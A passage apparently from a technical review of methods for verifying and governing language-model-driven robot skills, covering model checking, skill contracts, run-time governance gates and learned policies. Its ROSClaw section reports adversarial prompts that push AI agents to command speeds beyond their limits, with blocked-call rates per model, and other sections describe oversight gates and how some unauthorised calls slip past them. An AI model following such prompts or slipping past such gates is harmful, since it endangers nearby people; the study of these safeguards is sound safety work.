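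X means "at the next step", so the global rule requires that whenever the robot observes a person, it stops at the next step. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robot state or an event in a skill can be a proposition in such a rule if someone specifies its meaning. In VASO, the labelling function specifies that meaning and also defines actions such as `forward()` and `stop()`, which send fixed velocities to the wheels.

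### From a counterexample to a revised skill

VASO first checks whether the local rule agrees with the global ones. For the task "move forward for 5 meters and turn left by 90 degrees", the model's first local rule was

G ((¬obstacle ∨ person) → X forward).

This rule tells the robot to drive on when it sees a person, while the global rule tells it to stop. VASO sent the model a sentence naming the conflict, and the model wrote a new rule:

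G (¬(obstacle ∨ person) → X forward).

A checker can't find this conflict just by testing whether some run satisfies both rules, because a run where nobody appears satisfies both. It must also require that a person can appear. In the developers' experiments, 89 per cent of skills had consistent rules at first, and 97 per cent did after one revision.

Once the rules agree, a planner model writes a program for the task, guided by the template. The first template was roughly this:

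```
while True:
  if people_observed() or obstacle_observed():
    break
  forward()
stop()
```

VASO translates the program into an automaton for NuSMV, the model checker on which BehaVerify's nuXmv is based. Each command becomes a state, and the labelling function determines which propositions hold there. NuSMV then checks the automaton against the rules. The plan failed a second local rule,

F (¬person ∧ ¬obstacle) → F ¬stop,

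which means "if the way is clear at some moment, the robot does something other than stop at some moment". To see why, suppose a person is standing in front of the robot at the start. The robot leaves the loop and stops. The person then walks away, but the program never returns to the loop, so the robot stays where it is for ever.

VASO turns such a counterexample into written criticism, and the model uses it to revise the labelling function and the template. The developers call the criticism a "textual gradient", although nobody computes a derivative and the model's weights don't change. After ten revisions, the program stayed in its loop and looked for people and obstacles each time. Its automaton is roughly:

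```
next(action) := case
  people_observed   : stop;
  obstacle_observed : stop;
  TRUE              : forward;
esac;
```

This automaton satisfies the stop rule no matter how often people appear. But a robot that drove one step, met a person and then stood still forever would satisfy the local rule, because it moved once. The developers probably wanted the robot to move again each time the way clears, which requires a G in front of the whole formula, as in Ingrand's battery properties.

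The rules also leave out the task itself. The user asked for five metres and a left turn, but the revised template doesn't measure distance or make a turn. The developers therefore measure task completion separately, in simulation.

### A drone that climbs too high

A plan for the quadcopter is a list of velocities, one for each second. The global rules require the quadcopter to stay below 10 metres, fly no faster than 1 m/s, and change its velocity by no more than 1 m/s between commands. The first template for flying in a square had the quadcopter climb at 1 m/s for ten seconds, which takes it to exactly 10 metres and breaks the height rule. The model halved the climbing speed, and the developers report that the revised skill then satisfied every rule.

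But VASO's planner writes a new plan for every request, so one correct plan doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. At a corner of the square, the drone switches from flying east to flying south at the same speed v, so its velocity changes by √2·v. At 0.5 m/s, the change is 0.71 m/s, which is within the limit. At 0.9 m/s, the speed in one of the developers' test requests, the same template produces a change of 1.27 m/s. A good planner could add a slower step before each corner, but someone would have to check the new plan to know whether it had.

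### What the checker knows about people and wind

In VASO's problem statement, the plan operates in an environment model that contains all possible transitions. The plan-level check leaves this model out. It asks only whether

π ⊨ φ,

where π is the plan and φ is a rule. The printed procedure for building the automaton also turns the plan into a single chain of states, one for each command. A command such as `forward()` contains no information about whether a person is present. If the checker treats "person observed" as false throughout the chain, the stop rule holds trivially, and the proof has no bearing on how the robot behaves around people.

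The developers' example suggests that their checker did more than this. The first `drive` plan fails its local rule only if something blocks the way and later leaves, so the model must have let observations change. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that VASO's developers use for comparison, uses NuSMV plans in which a traffic light or an oncoming car can appear or disappear at any step. If VASO's plans run in a similar model, a proof of the stop rule covers people who appear at any moment, just as the permissive model of Raïs and colleagues covers every order of events. Without a stated environment model, a reader can't tell which guarantee a particular plan has.

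The checker calculates the drone's altitude by adding up the commanded velocities. This assumes that the drone follows each command exactly and that there is no wind. The developers attribute the altitude violation to the drone rising a little further before the next command arrives, but their calculation doesn't include this effect. The plan failed because its calculated altitude reached exactly 10 metres, and the rule requires the drone to stay below 10. A plan that peaked at 9.9 metres would pass the check, but a real drone following it would break the rule if it overshot by 20 centimetres.

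An earlier system makes its assumptions about the environment explicit. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, use specifications of the form

φₑ → φₛ,

where φₑ describes what the environment may do and φₛ what the robot must then guarantee. When an assumption fails during operation, a language model proposes new skills. In one example, a robot is carrying a full cup, and the specification assumes that a cup can become empty only on a table. The cup becomes empty on the way, and the robot may not take an empty cup into the next area. A new skill takes it back to where it can refill the cup.

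A formal tool checks whether the robot can satisfy the updated specification with the new skill, for every environment behavior that the assumptions allow. If the robot can't, the language model receives a description of how the environment could make it fail. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 12 such violations.

VASO uses formal verification to improve skills that a language model writes. Its developers believe it is the first framework to do so, but this holds only for skills that, like VASO's, include code and are meant for reuse. Fifteen months earlier, INPROVF had combined a model that writes skills, a formal check and written feedback. INPROVF's skills describe changes of state without any code, and the system writes them to repair one failure at a time.

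### Wrong labels and false proofs

A labelling function groups together all robot states that have the same labels, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains. The model checker uses only these labels, so it can't detect when a label is wrong.

In VASO's `drive` skill, `people_observed()` queries the detector for "people". If the detector's label for people were "person", the function would always return false. NuSMV would still correctly prove that the robot stops whenever `people_observed` is true, but the real robot would drive towards people without stopping.

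Labels for commands can be wrong too, as the developers show with the drone's speed limit. Each velocity has a north, an east and a downward component. For the command (0.8, 0.6, −0.5), a faulty labelling function includes only the first two:

√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0.

This satisfies the limit of 1 m/s. Including the vertical component gives

√(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12,

so the drone would fly too fast even though its plan had passed verification. Testing the function on a purely vertical velocity would have revealed the error immediately.

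The developers' printed labelling code for the drone seems to contain a similar mistake, which is easy to overlook when reading the code. It calculates altitude by adding the downward velocity, so a climb produces a negative altitude. The code would put a drone that climbed at 1 m/s for 20 seconds at −20 metres, and the rule "below 10 metres" would hold. The developers print only part of the code and report that their checker did detect the climb to 10 metres, so the version they ran presumably had the correct sign.

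The VASO paper acknowledges that its labelling functions are generated and unverified, and that errors in them can invalidate the formal guarantees. It compares generated functions with handwritten ones and reports that the final safety score differed by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the feedback still helps the model improve its skills, but weaker evidence about safety, because an average over many plans can hide a single label that never detects people.

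VASO also verifies skills only when they run one at a time. In the `drive` skill, `speed()` returns the last speed that the skill itself commanded. Even if `drive` and a second skill had each passed verification alone, `drive` could command a stop and record a speed of zero while the second skill, running at the same time, drove the robot forward.

### How to read the 97 per cent

The developers report results for 11 rules and 400 plans, with 40 plans for each skill. Their safety score for a plan is the share of N rules it satisfies:

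Safety(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π ⊨ φᵢ].

The term in the sum is 1 if the plan satisfies rule φᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. The headline figure of 97.2 per cent is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, so the percentage of plans that satisfy all their rules may be lower. If each plan has three global rules and one local rule, there are on average 0.028 × 4 ≈ 0.11 violations per plan. If each violation is in a different plan, 11 per cent of plans break a rule. With six rules per plan, it could be 17 per cent.

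Some rules are also much easier to satisfy than others. For example, the Jackal must stay below 0.5 m/s, and its `forward()` function always drives at 0.3 m/s, so any plan that uses only the skill's own functions satisfies this rule, even one that ignores people.

One of the drone's rules has the opposite problem. It requires zero velocity whenever the altitude is zero. This forbids taking off if the checker reads the altitude before each command, and forbids the final movement of a landing if it reads the altitude afterwards. No plan that takes off from the ground and returns exactly to it can satisfy the rule as printed, so the developers must have tested a different version or calculated the labels differently. Other researchers can't find out which until the developers publish their code, which they promise to do once the work has been accepted.

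The developers also report a score of 96.6 per cent for VASO in a comparison with other planners. The gap between the two scores is consistent with the small difference they found between handwritten and generated labelling functions. If that explains the gap, the headline figure is for the version that still needs a person to write the labels.

Two of the other methods in the comparison also learn from a model checker. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), called RLVF in later comparisons, ranks a language model's plans by the number of rules they satisfy and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. LAD-VF leaves the model unchanged and revises its prompt.

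| Method | What the feedback changes | Safety score in VASO's tests |
|---|---|---|
| RLVF | The model's weights | 93.5% |
| LAD-VF | The prompt | About 85% |
| VASO | The skill | 97.2% |

VASO used fewer than 100 training samples per skill and about a quarter of the training time that fine-tuning needed. The developers attribute its lead over LAD-VF to the structure of the skills. But a VASO skill also gives the planner tested functions and a program to imitate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the structure alone contributes.

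The ranking can change with the task. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, RLVF scored 97.8 per cent on driving rules and LAD-VF 86.0 per cent. On an indoor delivery robot with different rules, RLVF scored 63 per cent and LAD-VF 88 per cent. LAD-VF's score also fell from 86 per cent with three rules to 71 per cent with ten. One of its rules was G (pedestrian → F stop), which Yang and colleagues explain as always stopping after observing a pedestrian. F sets no deadline, so a robot that passed the pedestrian and stopped an hour later would satisfy the rule. VASO's use of X is much stricter.

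VASO tested four revised skills on new requests, using five new prompts for each skill. The planner wrote five plans per prompt, or 25 for each skill. Depending on the skill, the safety score was between 92 and 100 per cent, and the robot completed between 80 and 96 per cent of the tasks. The new prompts were similar to those used during revision. For example, one old prompt asked the robot to drive 5 metres and turn left, while a new one asked it to drive 3 metres, turn right and drive another 2. The results show that a revised skill can work with different distances and wording, but not that it would work for a new kind of task.

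### RESET: revise the code first, then freeze it

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to revise robot skills, but it finishes all revisions before the real robot uses the skills. It starts with one successful demonstration on a real robot. It then rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator and derives a success criterion from the objects' final positions, and a person confirms the criterion.

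A coding agent writes a program of skill calls with checks before and after each call. It runs the program in the simulator, finds the first step that went wrong and revises either the plan or the code inside a skill. A new version replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often on a separate set of object layouts. This test is an automatic form of the approval that a governed skill needs. When practice ends, Sun and colleagues freeze the program, and the robot runs it without calling a language model.

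Detailed feedback was essential in their tests. Starting from programs that never succeeded, the agent reached a success rate of 100 per cent on a task that involved passing a mug between two arms, and 98 per cent on one that involved opening a drawer. When it learned only whether each run had succeeded, it reached 12 per cent on the mug task and 0 per cent on the drawer task. Outside robotics, *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the text-matching patterns that language models wrote.

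The frozen programs succeeded in an average of 97 per cent of simulated runs on eight tasks with 50 new layouts each, compared with 27 per cent for programs that the agent wrote without practice. On four physical robots, the frozen programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials, or 80 per cent. Results ranged from 76 of 80 on a pair of Franka arms to 13 of 40 on a humanoid, whose base shifted when its arms moved, which the simulator didn't include.

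RESET proves nothing about untested layouts. Its advantage is that the robot later runs the same program that was tested, so the test results apply directly to it. VASO's planner writes a new plan for each request, so results for earlier plans only indicate how likely the next one is to comply. If the robot's developers check every new plan and reject those that fail, each plan that passes is proven to comply, as long as VASO's labels and environment model are right.

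RESET can also fail when its model of the world is wrong. Sun and colleagues tested this by lowering the simulated table by 2 centimetres. The first program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height for the lowered table and succeeded in 98 per cent of practice runs, so the agent had almost nothing to correct. In three attempts, the resulting program succeeded only 18 to 20 per cent of the time with the table at the correct height. After practice at the correct height, the success rate was 96 per cent.

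The success criterion can be wrong too. One criterion for placing a carton required only that it be on a box, so a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100 per cent. The same program scored zero under the criterion derived from the demonstration, which required the carton to be upright.

RESET detects errors in the simulated scene by replaying the demonstration's recorded arm movements in it and comparing the results with the camera images. This comparison flagged 13 of the 16 changes in size or table height that made a working skill fail. It can't detect a wrong weight or friction, so the agent also practises with different values for both. This raised the mug program's success rate from 10 to 100 per cent when the mug was three times as heavy, but the program still failed every time with a drawer three times as heavy.

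## Governing skill calls at run time: permissions, versions and limits

A check before execution uses the skills, permissions and surroundings as they are at that moment, and all three can change before the robot acts. The tea robot's plan may pass in the morning, but by the afternoon the owner may have withdrawn permission to use the arm, a developer may have installed a new version of `pick`, or Jonas may be standing in the hallway. Some designs add a layer that decides whether to allow each skill call just before it runs, then monitors the call until it ends. This layer can also check who is making the call, which SafeGate's task contracts leave out.

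### One call through a governance layer

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose such a layer. A planning agent, for example a language model, can only request a skill, and the layer decides whether the robot carries out the request. Each skill comes as a capability package with a declaration that the layer can read. Their example is a package for grasping:

| Part of the declaration | Content for grasping |
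|---|---|
| Inputs | An object and a grasp pose |
| Preconditions | The object is visible and the arm is ready |
| Postcondition | The robot holds the object securely |
| Permission | Manipulation |
| Risk | Medium |
| Rollback | Release the object and retract the arm |
| Environments | Simulation; real robots only with a guard |

Suppose a robot has to fetch an object from a workspace that it shares with people. When the agent requests the grasp, the call goes through these steps:

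1. Admission looks up the package and tests whether this environment and the current permissions allow the skill at all. It can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a person.
2. The policy check examines this particular call, including its force, speed and location. It can allow, change or deny the call, or refer it to a person. Because people are nearby, it lowers the force and speed.
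3. The robot starts the grasp, and a watcher follows the sensor readings and the progress of the skill.
4. A person comes close. The layer pauses the grasp, alerts a human supervisor, and resumes once the person has left.
5. If the grip becomes unstable, a recovery manager starts a routine that repositions the object safely.
6. An audit log records the request, each decision, the pause and the outcome.

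Changing the call in step 2 can cause a new problem, as correcting the fleet robots' plans did. A weaker grip is gentler on people but more likely to drop a heavy object, so the changed call needs its own check.

Qin and colleagues prove that no call reaches the robot without passing admission and the policy check. They assume that the robot accepts commands only from the layer that runs these checks, and an engineer has to establish this separately for each machine. The proof also doesn't show that the rules are right. In the simulated tests, the two checks let through 17 of 507 unauthorised calls.

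Those tests used an arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 randomised trials for each method. Half the trials contained an unauthorised call, and the other half a fault during execution, such as excessive force. The layer stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised calls on average, compared with 59.5 per cent for a simpler set of fixed rules. Two filters modelled on earlier systems did equally well because they used the same admission and policy rules. None of the methods rejected a legitimate call, but legitimate and unauthorised calls were clearly distinct in the simulation and may not be in real workplaces.

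The watcher detected 61.3 per cent of the faults, but the simulation's inputs largely determine this figure. The simulation decides at random whether the watcher detects a fault, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment, and these probabilities average 0.6. The watcher detected only 24.8 per cent of people who came too close, because it ignores people unless the robot is in its "human-shared" setting. It wouldn't react if someone unexpectedly walked up to a robot in the setting for other real-world work.

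The robot recovered from 90.7 per cent of recoverable failures with the layer and 33.4 per cent without it. These recoveries also took place in simulation, with random draws in place of the human supervisor's approvals. Qin and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

### How often language models propose forbidden calls

*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler gate on three physical robots: a wheeled TurtleBot3, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1. ROSClaw connects a language-model agent to ROS 2 through eight tools, such as one for sending a command and one for reading a sensor. Before a tool call runs, a validator checks it against an allowlist of interfaces and against speed limits. On the TurtleBot3, the agent could send velocities, set navigation goals and read sensors, with speed limited to 1 m/s and turning to 1.5 radians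 per second. When the validator blocks a call, it returns the reason so the agent can revise its plan.

Cardenas and colleagues wrote ten prompts to push the agent to exceed its limits, for example by demanding maximum speed. They ran each prompt ten times with each of four models on the TurtleBot3 and counted the runs with at least one blocked call. The last column gives each model's results on 20 ordinary tasks.

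| Model | Runs with a blocked call | Blocked calls in 100 runs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 100 | 18 | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 100 | 32 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 of 100 | 78 | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 of 100 | 121 | 66.8% |

Llama 4 proposed forbidden calls in almost five times as many runs as GPT-5.2. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could easily be due to chance. In runs with a blocked call, the validator blocked between two and three calls on average, so one refusal often didn't change the model's behaviour. The models ranked in the same order on the other two robots, with rates from 12 to 48 per cent on the Go2 and from 14 to 54 per cent on the G1. All four models were early-2026 versions, and Cardenas and colleagues don't present the ranking as lasting.

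Telling the model the numerical limits may also help. When GPT-5.2's instructions included them, the share of runs with a blocked call fell from 12 to 9 per cent in ROSClaw and from 22 to 14 per cent in ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. With 100 runs per setting, either drop could be due to chance.

Cardenas and colleagues report that the validator stopped every out-of-policy call, but this is true by definition because they count a call as out of policy only if the validator blocks it. A call that drove the robot towards a person at 0.9 m/s would respect the speed limit. An optional guard blocks forward motion when a laser sensor measures an obstacle within 35 cm, but Cardenas and colleagues leave general collision avoidance to other layers.

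### What a contract adds to a type

A gate can compare a call with more than a speed limit if the skill declares more about itself. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, define a contract for an embodied capability module (ECM), their term for a packaged skill. It has six parts:

| Part | What it covers | Example for a grasping skill |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Inputs, outputs, units, coordinate frames and time limits | Positions relative to the robot's base; five seconds to finish |
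| Behaviour | Preconditions, postconditions and invariants | The gripper is open and the object is less than 1 metre away |
| Resources | Sensors, motors, computing power, control rate and exclusive use | A wrist camera at 30 images per second; sole use of the gripper |
| Permissions | Access to places, people, data and networks | May work within 0.5 metres of a person |
| Recovery | Kinds of failure, retries and how to stop | Three attempts, then a person takes over |
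| Version | Version number, dependencies and type of change | Version 2.1.0; needs arm driver 3.0 or later |

The resources part describes the robot hardware a skill needs. For example, a skill that relies on a wrist force sensor is incompatible with a robot that has only fingertip pressure sensors.

Two skills can match by type and still fail together. Suppose one skill finds a cup and returns its position as three numbers in metres, (1.0, 0, 0), measured from the robot's base. A grasping skill also takes three numbers in metres, but measures them from the camera. The camera sits 0.5 metres in front of the base's origin and 0.2 metres to its left, and it points 90 degrees to the left. Subtracting the camera's position from the cup's gives (0.5, −0.2, 0), and turning the axes by 90 degrees gives the correct input, (−0.2, −0.5, 0). If the grasping skill uses the original numbers instead, it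 misses by

√(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.30 metres.

Qin and colleagues confirmed this error with ROS 2's own coordinate software. Their contract checker rejects the pair in advance because the declared frames differ and nobody has registered a conversion between them. But it compares only the frames' names, so it would accept two skills that use the same name for different frames.

Type checking also doesn't detect conflicts over exclusive resources, such as a robot's wheels, which only one program should control at a time. In a simulation, one program drove a TurtleBot3 forward by 37 to 77 cm in four seconds. When a second program sent its own velocities at the same time, the robot moved only 2 to 8 cm, even though each program's commands were valid.

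Qin and colleagues tested how often contracts would predict real failures, using bugs that other developers had documented. They selected 32 bugs caused by mismatched interfaces from a collection of 221 ROS bugs, and their checker predicted 10 of them. It also predicted 10 of 16 bugs in a separate ROS 2 collection. The best conventional check, which compares message types and delivery settings, predicted two in the first collection and three in the second.

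Version changes account for 11 of the 20 correct predictions, signatures for four, behaviour for three and resources for two. In one of the version bugs, a module still used a name that its supplier had changed. The conventional check found the same three behaviour bugs. The recovery part predicted neither of the two recovery bugs. The study provides no evidence about permissions, which are central to a governed skill, because there were no documented permission bugs to test.

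Qin and colleagues already knew about the bugs when they wrote the contracts for these old modules. To limit this bias, they had a software agent rebuild the relevant fields from public files without knowing about the bugs. The agent's results supported all 20 predictions that remain, and three of its other results led them to correct their own cases, which lowered the score on the ROS 2 collection from 71 to 62 per cent. They also gave the checker the repaired interfaces for six of the bugs, and it accepted five.

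### Replacing a skill with a new version

A new version of a skill can break its contract even when its types stay the same. In an example from *ECM Contracts*, version 2.0 of a grasping skill takes the same inputs as version 1.0 but needs a graphics processor. After a failed grasp, version 2.0 tries a new pose, whereas version 1.0 repeated the same pose with more force. A planner that relies on the old behaviour may no longer work correctly.

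In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) treat each new version of a skill as a candidate that the robot's planner can't call until the candidate has passed several tests. The upgrade software registers the candidate and runs four compatibility checks. The interface check tests whether the existing planner can still call the skill. The policy check tests whether the current rules cover everything the new version may do. The behaviour check compares success, timing, retries and violations with the old version's. The recovery check tests whether the robot can still stop the skill, use a fallback and restore the old version.

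The candidate then runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with added noise, delays and missing tools. In the next step, shadow deployment, the old version controls the robot while the candidate receives the same live inputs, and the software compares their outputs. The robot has only one arm, so the candidate moves a simulated one.

If the results are good enough, the candidate replaces the old version, perhaps only in some environments. Monitoring continues, and if performance or safety gets worse, the software can restore the old version. For the grasping skill, shadow deployment could show that version 2.0 chooses a different pose, but not whether the real fingers would slip there. Once the two versions choose different movements, the live camera records only the results of the old version's movements.

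Qin and colleagues tested their prototype in a physics simulator, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds. When each new version immediately replaced the old one, the robot completed 72.9 per cent of tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60 per cent by the last round. With the staged process, it completed 67.4 per cent of tasks and had no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed 40 per cent of the regressions, which the sandbox alone would have missed.

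Six rounds with each of 15 seeds give 90 rounds. Even if they were independent, finding no unsafe activations would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent per round. Restoring the old version worked in 79.8 per cent of cases where the new one got worse after activation, so about one in five rollbacks failed. This matters more for a robot that revises its own skills, as in VASO, because it may produce new candidates often. Restoring the software also doesn't undo what the robot has done, so version 1.0 may have to work around a cup that version 2.0 broke.

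### A verified rule for stopping

A supervisor can also monitor the robot without tracking which skill is running. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built one in *Safe-ROS* for an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a separate safety program has one rule, which is to stop the robot immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

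The safety program is a small set of explicit rules written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on stated beliefs and goals. A model checker runs this program directly, so the result applies to the code itself, not to a separate model of it. Benjumea and colleagues use Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool, to verify the code that connects the safety program to the robot. They report that both verifications succeeded, and also tested the complete system in simulation and in a laboratory.

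They state that Safe-ROS doesn't verify sensor processing, communication within ROS or the safety of the system as a whole. The stopping rule shows why this matters. A robot that moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs

0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 metres

to stop, or just over 6 cm. It would hit an obstacle that it first detected at 5 cm, although the program had obeyed its rule perfectly. To prove that the robot avoids obstacles, one would need a speed limit, a braking model and a bound on the delay, as in the proofs by Knüppel and colleagues.

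The rule also depends on detecting obstacles. In the prototype, the navigation software and the safety program use the same two-dimensional laser scan, which another program produces from three-dimensional data. If the scan omits an overhanging pipe, neither can react to it. The safety program makes its decisions independently, but a single sensor fault can cause errors in both.

### What a gate on each call cannot decide

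A sequence of permitted calls can still be harmful. Suppose the owner allows the tea robot to put a box down in the hallway, because one box leaves enough room to pass. After four such calls, the boxes block the front door. In symbols,

permitted(c₁) ∧ … ∧ permitted(cₙ) ⇏ safe(c₁, …, cₙ).

A gate that records earlier calls could enforce a limit of one box, but someone has to think of that rule, and the gate needs an accurate count of the boxes. Similarly, the ECM framework includes a separate test for whole chains because a chain can take too long even when each pair of neighbouring skills is compatible. Other harms depend on facts that appear in none of the calls. For example, handing Mira her tablets once is helpful, but it is dangerous if Jonas gave her the same dose an hour earlier.

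Denying a call or stopping a skill can be harmful too. If the governance layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* crashes, all actions halt by default, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause failures when timing is critical. They add that a physical task often can't pause safely unless the system preserves its state. For example, an arm that pauses while lifting a cup has to keep gripping it.

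Their grasping package declares "release and retract" as its rollback. This is sensible while the cup is on the shelf, but if the robot is holding hot tea over Mira's lap, letting go would scald her. A contract can name a different way to stop for each skill, but the right choice also depends on where the robot is and what it is holding.

A stop is itself a skill, with its own start set. Unlike the next skill in a plan, it has to work from more than the end states of the skill before it, because the interruption can come at any moment. If D(A) is the set of all states that skill A can pass through while it runs, the condition is

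D(A) ⊆ I(stop).

For a wheeled inspection robot in a storage room, braking probably satisfies this condition almost everywhere. A drone would fall if it switched off its motors in flight, and it can land safely only if the ground below is clear.

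## Learned policies inside typed skills: vision-language-action models

A skill can keep its typed interface when a learned policy replaces the code behind it. The planner still calls `pick(blue_cup)`, and the robot's software turns the call into an instruction such as "pick up the blue cup". A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes this instruction and the current camera images and outputs a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk. After the robot carries out the chunk, the VLA generates the next one from new camera images.

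*HoloAgent-0* (2026) describes such an interface. A skill's body can be a learned model, a classical controller or a mixture. All of these use the same commands and status messages, so a developer can swap one for another without changing the planner. Rui and colleagues hope that learned bodies will also spare developers from writing a new controller for each new object or appliance.

### Which parts of the contract become predictions

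A learned body changes what some of the contract's clauses mean.

| Part of the contract | With a learned body |
|---|---|
| Kinds of parameters | Software still enforces them before the call |
| Permissions and time limits | Code outside the policy still enforces them |
| Precondition | Software can test the declared condition, but success from this state also depends on the training data |
| Invariant | The policy may break it at any moment, and a monitor has to notice |
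| Effect | It follows in some share of runs |
| End of the skill | Another program usually has to decide when the skill has finished |

The last row reflects a practical problem that Rui and colleagues encountered. Their VLAs had no reliable signal for stopping, so the researchers limited each skill to between 800 and 1,500 simulator steps. During this time, a vision-language model uses the camera images to assess whether the skill's effect has been achieved.

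A skill can also predict its own effects. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), one model generates both the movement and predictions of which facts will hold as the movement proceeds. A monitor can use these predictions to track the skill's execution, and a standard planner can use them to combine skills. But if the model mistakes a closed drawer for an open one, both the movement and the predictions may be wrong.

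### EmbodiedSkills: fixed checks around a learned policy

*EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a VLA inside a loop that ordinary code controls. A skill's contract lists its typed inputs and outputs, prerequisites, the operation, the resulting state change, and how the skill reports failure. A vision-language model proposes the next operation, and the code decides whether to allow it.

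Suppose the robot has to place a container on a plate. The loop works roughly like this:

1. The vision-language model studies the scene and divides the task into subgoals, such as "pick up the container".
2. The code checks that a subgoal, a current image and the robot's state are available.
3. The VLA generates a chunk for this subgoal. The code accepts the chunk only if it is short enough, has the right format and valid numbers, and belongs to the current subgoal and image.
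4. The robot executes the chunk, and the vision-language model judges the result from new images. It can move to the next subgoal, continue with another chunk, look again, change the plan or start a recovery.

A correctly typed chunk may be based on an old image, so the code checks that the chunk's information is current. If someone moves the container, it discards the results that depended on the container's earlier position.

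However, these checks don't determine whether the chunk would drive the arm into the plate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong subgoal can also satisfy every format rule. As printed, the rule for ending a run only tests whether the model has output a request to end it. Unless the software withholds that option, the run can end early if the model misidentifies the container as being on the plate.

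### What the EmbodiedSkills experiments measure

Wang and colleagues trained a separate version of π0.5, a widely used VLA, for each of the 50 two-armed tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0. These versions had an average success rate of 86.2 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for π0.5 in an earlier study. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, they reached 97.4 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for the published π0.5 model. On four tasks where the robot has to remember earlier events, they reached only 12.5 per cent, but the best published result they list is 7.3 per cent.

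They then removed parts of the loop and ran each version 100 times on every RoboTwin task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 86.2% |
| No checks between chunks | 48.2% |
| Instruction for the whole task instead of subgoals | 34.4% |
| One 32-step chunk per subgoal | 19.5% |

Without checks, the robot executes a fixed number of chunks for each subgoal. If the gripper needs longer than usual to reach the container, the software may move on to "place it on the plate" while the gripper is still empty.

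The 38-point drop probably overstates what checking adds to an ordinary policy. Wang and colleagues trained their policies on demonstrations of individual subtasks, so these policies need to be told which subtask to perform and when to move to the next. The π0.5 model in the earlier study reached 82.7 per cent, apparently without a checking loop.

It is also unclear what the figure of 86.2 per cent measures. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the trained policies and describe the ablation as a separate evaluation, but the full loop has exactly the same success rate on all 50 tasks. Two independent series of 100 runs per task would almost never agree so closely, so the numbers probably come from the same runs. Every version kept the prerequisite checks and the recovery phase, so the experiment does not show how much either contributes.

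### Why a smooth generator can produce invalid actions

In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) argue that some failures come from the structure of the policy and won't disappear with more training data. They call an action a hallucination if executing it would violate a physical constraint, for example by moving the arm through a solid object. Their main results assume that the policy knows the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, so none of these failures come from poor perception.

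Many VLAs generate an action by drawing random noise z and transforming it into an action. Soh and Lim assume that this transformation is continuous, so that a tiny change in the noise causes only a tiny change in the action. Suppose the tea robot's arm can reach the blue cup by passing to the left or right of the tall jar. The argument then has four steps:

1. The valid movements form two separate regions, left and right, with collisions in between.
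2. Some noise values produce a movement on the left and others one on the right.
3. If the noise changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the movement changes gradually too. Somewhere along the way, the arm hits the jar.
4. Noise values close to that point also produce collisions. Together they have a positive probability, so the policy will sometimes choose one.

To estimate how often this happens, let a be the arm's sideways distance in centimetres from the jar's centre as it passes, and suppose the arm hits the jar whenever a is between −10 and 10. The policy draws z from a standard normal distribution and sets a = Lz, capped at 15 cm to either side. With L = 100, the arm hits the jar when z is between −0.1 and 0.1, or 8 per cent of the time. With L = 1,000, the policy switches sides ten times as sharply, and the arm hits the jar 0.8 per cent of the time.

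Soh and Lim prove a general lower bound on the probability H of a hallucination. If the action never changes faster than L as the noise changes, the bound is

H ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ].

Here pᵢ is the probability of an action in valid region i, W is the width of the forbidden margin around each region, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the jar example, W/L is 10/100 = 0.1, and the bound gives exactly 8 per cent. In small experiments with two common kinds of generator, the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of regions the policy covered.

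A policy can avoid the problem by always passing on the left, or by choosing a side in a discrete step before generating the movement, so the theorem doesn't show that every VLA must hallucinate. Soh and Lim recommend such discrete choices, and a typed call could supply one, for example `pick(blue_cup, side=left)`. The planner would then need information about whether the left side is clear.

Precision causes a different difficulty. When a robot puts a round peg into a hole, the peg can turn about its own axis and slide in or out, but its other four degrees of freedom, out of six, must be almost exactly right. Halving the tolerance in all four makes the valid region about 2⁴ = 16 times smaller, so the generator has to concentrate its actions about 16 times more densely to succeed as often.

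This is difficult in one step but easier in many small ones. In Soh and Lim's theorem, if no step shrinks distances by more than 10 per cent, the minimum number of steps rises by four or five each time the tolerance is halved. They offer this as a reason generators that refine an action repeatedly do well on tasks involving contact.

### Long tasks and imperfect verifiers

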